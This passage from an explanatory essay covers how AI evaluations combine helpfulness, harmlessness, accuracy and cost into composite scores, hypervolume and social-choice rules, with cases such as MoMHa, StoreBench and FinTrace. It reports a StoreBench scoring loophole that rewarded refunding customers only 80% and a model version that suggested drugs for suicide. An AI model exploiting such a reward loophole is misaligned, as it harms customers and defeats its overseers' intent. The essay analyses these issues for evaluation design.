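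| Test on helpfulness and harmlessness | Result |
|---|---|
| OPT-350M | HaM dominated both alternatives |
| OPT-6.7B | HaM dominated SCA but not RiC |
| OPT-350M with additional training on generated responses | No method dominated another |

HaM did better with harmlessness and humor, where it dominated both alternatives in all three tests. These comparisons don't depend on a reference point or weights, so when one front dominates, they are good evidence for that method. When the fronts cross, they can't establish which method is better.

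Covering the whole front can mean including versions that give dangerous answers. When a user asked about drugs for suicide, one version suggested some, while another said it couldn't give medical advice. A version at the most helpful end still raises the hypervolume because it adds area. A developer who uses hypervolume as the target therefore needs a separate rule about which versions may reach users.

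### What happened when safety left the target

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, applied a composite score to the program around a language model, called a harness. It writes the prompts, decides which model to call and processes the answers. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote the harness, and a new version replaced the old one only if it had a higher value of

*R* = accuracy + safety − token penalty

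The penalty makes saving 1,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, worth one percentage point of accuracy. The safety score averages two attributes, the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of matching harmless requests answered. A harness scores 0.5 if it either refuses everything or answers everything.

Mukherjee and Tanjim compared the full method, MoMHa, with an earlier one that searched for accuracy alone. They also tested MoMHa without the safety instructions for the coding agent.

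| Search | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.569 | 0.478 |
| MoMHa without its safety instructions | 0.716 | Little change from the full method |
| MoMHa | 0.781 | 0.539 |

The accuracy-only search's safety score was not much higher than that of a harness that answers everything. Its accuracy was also lower than MoMHa's, so in this case adding safety and token use to the target didn't require giving up accuracy. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the whole improvement to the added objectives. But MoMHa's instructions also included advice based on failures in earlier accuracy-only runs, which may explain part of it.

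The scoring rule also influenced how the system behaved. The harness that MoMHa found for the safety tests first sorts users by what they say about themselves, such as having a medical condition, and then decides whether to help with the request. It might refuse to buy alcohol for someone with hepatitis but buy it for someone else. Simply asking the model to reason step by step often led it to recommend a professional, which counted as a refusal even when the request was harmless. If the target had rewarded only refusals, the harness's selectivity would not have raised its score.

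Optimizing the objectives in sequence did worse than optimizing them together. Searching first for accuracy and then for lower token use gave an overall accuracy of 0.584 across the capability and safety tests, compared with 0.611 for the joint search, and used 95 more tokens per example. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that the first stage fixes the harness's structure before the second stage starts reducing token use.

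For the final comparison, they used a different formula:

*J* = accuracy × safety ÷ ln(tokens)

The change matters most for tokens. The most accurate competing method, DSPy, used 2,229 tokens per example on the capability tests, while MoMHa used 672. Under *R*, that saving is worth about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Under *J*, it is worth about 10 points at DSPy's accuracy of 0.542. (The published scores must also include some rescaling that the formula leaves out. One of them is 0.820, which would otherwise require examples of fewer than three tokens.)

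Mukherjee and Tanjim report that MoMHa still led under eight other combining formulas. This is unsurprising because MoMHa has higher average accuracy and safety than every outside method except DSPy, which is only 0.3 percentage points more accurate and at least 3 points less safe. On those two attributes alone, DSPy would rank above MoMHa only if a point of safety were worth less than about a tenth of a point of accuracy.

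### How details of the score shape behavior

StoreBench shows that normalization can determine whether a model learns at all. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to run a store, using the benchmark's composite score as the reward. The business part of the score can't fall below zero, so small and large losses scored the same. The untrained model almost never made a profit, and the first four training steps produced no useful signal.

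They then lowered the minimum business score to −2 for training, which gave the model credit for losing less. The share of test episodes ending in profit rose from 3% to 72%, and the share of orders shipped on time from 65% to 89%. The model still rarely changed prices or restocked, so it had become better at routine duties without learning much about running a business.

In FinTrace, Cao and colleagues used their scoring rules to select pairs of better and worse solutions, then trained Qwen3 models to prefer the better ones. The 8-billion-parameter model called about two tools per question before any training, and seven after training on reference solutions and then on these pairs. Its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.22 to 0.56, while both efficiency scores fell slightly. Cao and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, but someone who pays for each call might disagree.

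An early version of StoreBench gave full reliability credit for any refund above a minimum share of the price. The best strategy was therefore to refund customers only 80% of the price, and training a model on that score would have rewarded it for underpaying them. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found the loophole and made the credit proportional to the share refunded.

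## Who should set the trade-offs, and how should they be reported?

Anyone who publishes a ranking of AI models has to decide how much a gain in one attribute counts against a loss in another. An evaluator who wants to avoid that choice can publish the separate scores and let readers decide. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave value judgments to others in this way.

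### The dispute over value judgments in science

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that ethical judgments are part of science itself. His premise was that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

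Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decisions to people who know what is at stake. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If scientists report the probability that the batch is free of live virus, each of them can decide whether it is high enough.

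Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right probability, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted this among several serious difficulties for the view. Another is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability.

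Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists risk mistakes even when they choose methods and classify data, and that the people who later make decisions never see those choices. One of Douglas's examples is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists classified the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different tumor counts each time. In 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classifying a borderline growth as harmless risks weak regulation and more cancer, while classifying it as malignant risks unnecessary costs for industry. A regulator who sees only the total counts can't undo the pathologists' choice between those risks.

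Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers Jeffrey. Isaac Levi argued that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need ethical values. A defender of Jeffrey could also ask the pathologists to report borderline growths separately, but someone would still have to decide which growths are borderline.

### What separate scores leave undecided

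Publishing every model's score on every attribute corresponds to Jeffrey's proposal for science. It faces fewer difficulties than his proposal, because readers can calculate any composite score they like without a theory of probability. It also leaves out the exchange rate between attributes, which, unlike Rudner's value judgment, doesn't depend on the possibility of error.

Douglas's objection still applies to the scores themselves. Model A scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, while model C scores 50 and 90. Suppose that 50 of A's answers per hundred are clearly safe and 20 are borderline, while 88 of C's are clearly safe and 4 are borderline. The harmlessness scores of 60 and 90 then come from counting each borderline answer as half safe. Other rules give different scores:

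| Borderline answers count as | A's harmlessness | C's harmlessness | C wins if a point of harmlessness is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 | 92 | 1.82 points of helpfulness |
| Half safe | 60 | 90 | 1.33 |
| Harmful | 50 | 88 | 1.05 |

A reader who values a point of harmlessness at 1.5 points of helpfulness would choose A under the first rule and C under the other two. The reader can't tell from the published scores that this choice depends on the grader's instructions.

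Evaluators also choose which attributes to score. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers and sorted them by 11 common principles of AI ethics. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest were spread across the other seven principles, which include doing good and avoiding harm. The main search ended in August 2023, so newer safety benchmarks may have changed these shares. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on how bad a score has to be before a developer should change or withdraw a system.

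*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites Birhane and colleagues' analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, in which performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and concludes that no benchmark is neutral. Because the reviewers searched specifically for criticism, their review shows what kinds of problems exist, not how common they are.

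*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) takes a position close to Jeffrey's, arguing that evaluations should describe a model's values rather than prescribe them, and should report distributions instead of single verdicts. One of its examples of what to avoid is a 2022 Anthropic chart that combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy score. Johnson's own benchmark compares the spread of a model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Evaluators can use it to see whose values a model's answers resemble without judging whose values are right. But Johnson also holds that measuring a model is never neutral, because what evaluators choose to measure influences what developers build.

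### Who could choose the exchange rate?

If evaluators publish only separate scores, someone else has to choose between A and C. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether an AI system is aligned with human values without asking for whom, how closely and what must be given up. Developers, users, regulators and other affected people often want different things. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a governance problem that engineering alone cannot solve.

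Developers have to set some of the trade-offs, because training requires a target, and they know their systems best. But they profit from helpful products, while much of the harm falls on other people. Users know what help they need, but a fraudster who can choose the setting will choose a permissive one.

The people who might be harmed have the strongest claim to be heard, but they are hard to identify in advance and may never learn that a model was involved. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least ability to correct the system. People who might be harmed may also give no weight to the benefits for everyone else.

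Regulators can act for the public and answer to it, but one rule has to cover very different uses. They may also adopt someone else's trade-off without noticing. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. If the law refers to a composite score, the trade-offs chosen by the benchmark's designers become part of the policy.

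These groups can also share the decision. A regulator could set a floor on harmlessness to protect outsiders, and users could choose among the models that pass. A floor of 70 would rule out A and leave B, which scores 68 on helpfulness and 72 on harmlessness, and C. Users who value a point of harmlessness at less than a point of helpfulness would choose B, and the rest would choose C. This arrangement fits cases where the main harms to outsiders are known and testable. It doesn't settle how the regulator should choose the floor, and people will disagree about that too.

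### Pooling many people's judgments

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory to combine people's views. Developers already collect comparisons from paid reviewers and train reward models on them, which combines conflicting opinions in a way that nobody chose openly. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate method to be fairer, produce more accurate feedback on factual questions and win broader public acceptance, though they support this with arguments rather than measurements.

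The first decision is whom to ask. Developers have often recruited reviewers through services such as Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as organizers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting the affected people elect representatives. People who can't easily give feedback, such as small children, would need others to speak for them.

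The method should also discourage exaggeration. In one of their examples, two reviewers rate a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 makes the average 5 and the median 6. A 0 would lower the average to 4, which is closer to what the third reviewer wants, but leave the median at 6.

The same idea works for exchange rates. Suppose three people value a point of harmlessness at 1, 1.2 and 1.6 points of helpfulness. The mean is about 1.27, so A beats C. If the third person claims a rate of 5, the mean rises to 2.4 and C wins, as that person prefers. The median stays at 1.2, so A still wins. With two attributes and an odd number of people, each with a constant rate, the median also gives the same ranking as a majority vote on each pair of models. With three or more attributes, there is no single rate to take the median of, and majority votes can produce cycles again.

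Conitzer and colleagues also describe a system that learns the trade-off from people's explanations. Reviewers would rank responses and say how well each one satisfies several fixed principles. The system would learn to score responses on each principle, then learn a formula for combining the scores. The formula would be a separate component that people could inspect.

Social choice theory can't determine which voting rule is right. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each rank a different option first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses, of which a small group of reviewers compares only a few. The reward model therefore has to generalize to new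 responses, new prompts and people who weren't consulted. Even if it represents people's views fairly, the language model trained with it may not, because training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior.

Halpern and colleagues survey research that takes these features into account. One result identifies the voting rule hidden in ordinary reward learning. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

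probability that a reviewer prefers response *y* to response *z* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

where *r* is the reward. With unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the rewards, the best-fitting rewards make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards put responses in the order of their actual win rates against a randomly drawn alternative. This is the order of the Borda count.

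The set of responses in the data can therefore change the trade-off. Suppose 55% of reviewers rank a full answer first, a cautious answer second and a refusal last. The other 45% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. If the data contain only the full and cautious answers, the full answer gets the higher reward because it wins 55% of the time. If the data also contain the refusal, and all pairs are equally common, the full answer still wins 55% of its comparisons. But the cautious answer now gets the higher reward, even though the reviewers' preferences are the same, because it wins 72.5% of its comparisons (the average of 45% against the full answer and 100% against the refusal).

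Some researchers avoid a single compromise by training a separate reward model for each group of people, or by adapting one to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with competing goals could conflict.

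### Showing how the winner depends on the weights

Evaluators who don't want to choose an exchange rate can let readers apply their own, most simply by publishing the whole Pareto front. For a steerable model, this means listing each setting with the scores it produced, so readers can check whether a setting such as "80% harmless" gives them what they expect. The front becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. If models' ranks on each attribute are independent, one model beats the other on every attribute in half of all pairs when there are two attributes, but in fewer than 1% when there are eight.

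Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998, summarizes what happens across many possible weights. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Choose a combining formula and a scale for each attribute.
2. Draw weights at random from the range that people consider reasonable.
3. Rank the models with each set of weights.
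4. Report how often each model takes each place.

With two attributes, no random draws are necessary. If *w* is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − *w* the weight on harmlessness, the weighted sums of the raw scores are

A: 60 + 30*w*  B: 72 − 4*w*  C: 90 − 40*w*

A beats C when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. B never has the highest weighted sum, but it beats A when *w* is below 6/17 and C when *w* is above 1/2. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the results are:

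| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| B | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| C | 43% | 7% | 50% |

The analysis also reports the average weights with which each model wins. Helpfulness gets 71% of the weight on average when A wins and 21% when C wins. Readers can see which is closer to their own view.

A's 57% share depends on which weights count as reasonable, so it is not the probability that A is the better model. If everyone agrees that harmlessness deserves at least half the weight, A wins for only 14% of the remaining weights and C for 86%. The share also depends on the scale, and an earlier section showed that doubling the harmlessness scores reduces it to 40%. Reporting the threshold in terms of the original scores as well is therefore safer, because it holds on any scale and for any mix of readers. In this case, C wins if a point of harmlessness is worth more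 than 1.33 points of helpfulness.

The same analysis can cover other choices and measurement error. Hypervolume, for example, ranks A first when the reference point is (0, 0), but ranks C first once the harmlessness coordinate rises above 22.5 with the helpfulness coordinate still at 0. If every harmlessness coordinate from 0 to 50 is equally reasonable, A wins in 45% of cases and C in 55%. To allow for measurement error, the evaluator also draws the scores at random. With 45% of the weight on helpfulness, A leads C by 73.5 to 72. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, A stays ahead in about 84% of draws.

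### Writing preferences into hypervolume

Evaluators who do want to state a preference can build it into the measure by using weighted hypervolume, but few people could say how much weight each region of score space should get. Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Investigating and Exploiting the Bias of the Weighted Hypervolume*, ask a simpler question: how closely should the settings be spaced along each part of the front? They then calculate the weights that produce this spacing. For many settings along a front *s* = *g*(*h*), where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is harmlessness, they find that

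density at *h* ∝ √(−*g*′(*h*) × weight at *h*)

and therefore

weight at *h* ∝ (density at *h*)² ÷ (−*g*′(*h*))

On the curved front from earlier sections, where harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100 and *h* is helpfulness, unweighted hypervolume puts only 12.5% of the settings in the most cautious quarter of the helpfulness range. To space the settings evenly by helpfulness, the weight has to be proportional to 1 ÷ *h*, which makes it five times as high at a helpfulness of 10 as at 50. A developer who expects half of all users to want very cautious settings could ask for half of the settings to be in that quarter, spaced evenly within it and evenly across the rest of the range. The density of settings then has to be three times as high just below a helpfulness of 25 as just above it, and the weight nine times as high.

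This method was designed for two attributes and needs an estimate of the front's shape. For more attributes, *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) offers two types of weighting, which users can combine. One emphasizes a single attribute, and the other emphasizes the region around a preferred combination of scores. The method estimates the weighted hypervolume by drawing random points according to the weights and counting the share that the set of models dominates. Weighting extends the interpretation of hypervolume as the chance of meeting a random user's standards. The weights describe how common each pair of standards is, so evidence about users could replace the usual assumption that all pairs are equally common.

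Desirability functions express preferences one attribute at a time. In the version Emmerich describes, a person chooses a reservation level, with desirability 0, and an aspiration level, with desirability 1, and a rising curve connects the two. The ordinary hypervolume of the desirabilities equals a weighted hypervolume of the original scores, where the steepness of the curves determines the weights.

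Suppose the curves are straight lines and the levels are 40 and 90 for helpfulness and 50 and 90 for harmlessness:

| Model | Desirability of helpfulness | Desirability of harmlessness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

B wins when the reservation level for harmlessness is 50, but A wins by 0.50 to 0.39 when it is 30. People can more easily argue about whether a harmlessness score of 50 is worth nothing than about an abstract weight.

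If the curve is flat above 90, a model at (95, 60) ties with A even though it dominates A. Emmerich's condition for strict dominance compliance, that the weight must be positive almost everywhere, rules out such flat stretches. The curve must therefore keep rising, even if only slightly, for scores above the aspiration level, and it must not be completely flat below the reservation level if models can score there.

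Emmerich also covers cone-based hypervolume, which lets people set limits on the exchange rate instead of choosing a single rate. If a point of harmlessness is worth between 1.5 and 3 points of helpfulness, C beats both A and B at every rate in that range, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact rate.

### What a report should state

Rudner thought that scientific objectivity requires "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made." For a composite score or a hypervolume, that means stating:

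- the attributes, whether higher or lower is better on each, and who or what graded the answers, including borderline ones;
- the scale of each attribute, the ends of its range and where they came from;
- the reference point, if there is one, and the reason for choosing it;
- the weights and the exchange rate they imply in the original units;
- the combining formula, including any floors and the treatment of missing results;
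- every alternative the authors tried, including those that changed the ranking.

The separate scores should accompany this list so that readers can repeat the calculation with other choices.

Greater flexibility also makes it easier to pick a metric that favors one's own method. Three reference points, four ways of scaling, three sets of weights and three formulas can be combined in 108 ways. If two methods are equally good and each of five independent measures is equally likely to favor either one, there is a 97% chance that at least one measure favors the newer method. Real measures are correlated, so the chance is lower in practice, but authors who report only their best result can still mislead readers even if every number is correct.

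Authors should therefore publish their choices before they see the results, and label any measure they add later as an addition. If a rule depends on the models in the comparison, as min–max scaling does, they also need to settle the list of models in advance. A developer who knows how its models usually score can still choose a rule that favors them. A's developer, for example, could commit in advance to adding the raw scores, knowing that A is very helpful and not very safe. If the metric is meant to compare rival products, someone with no stake in the result should choose it.
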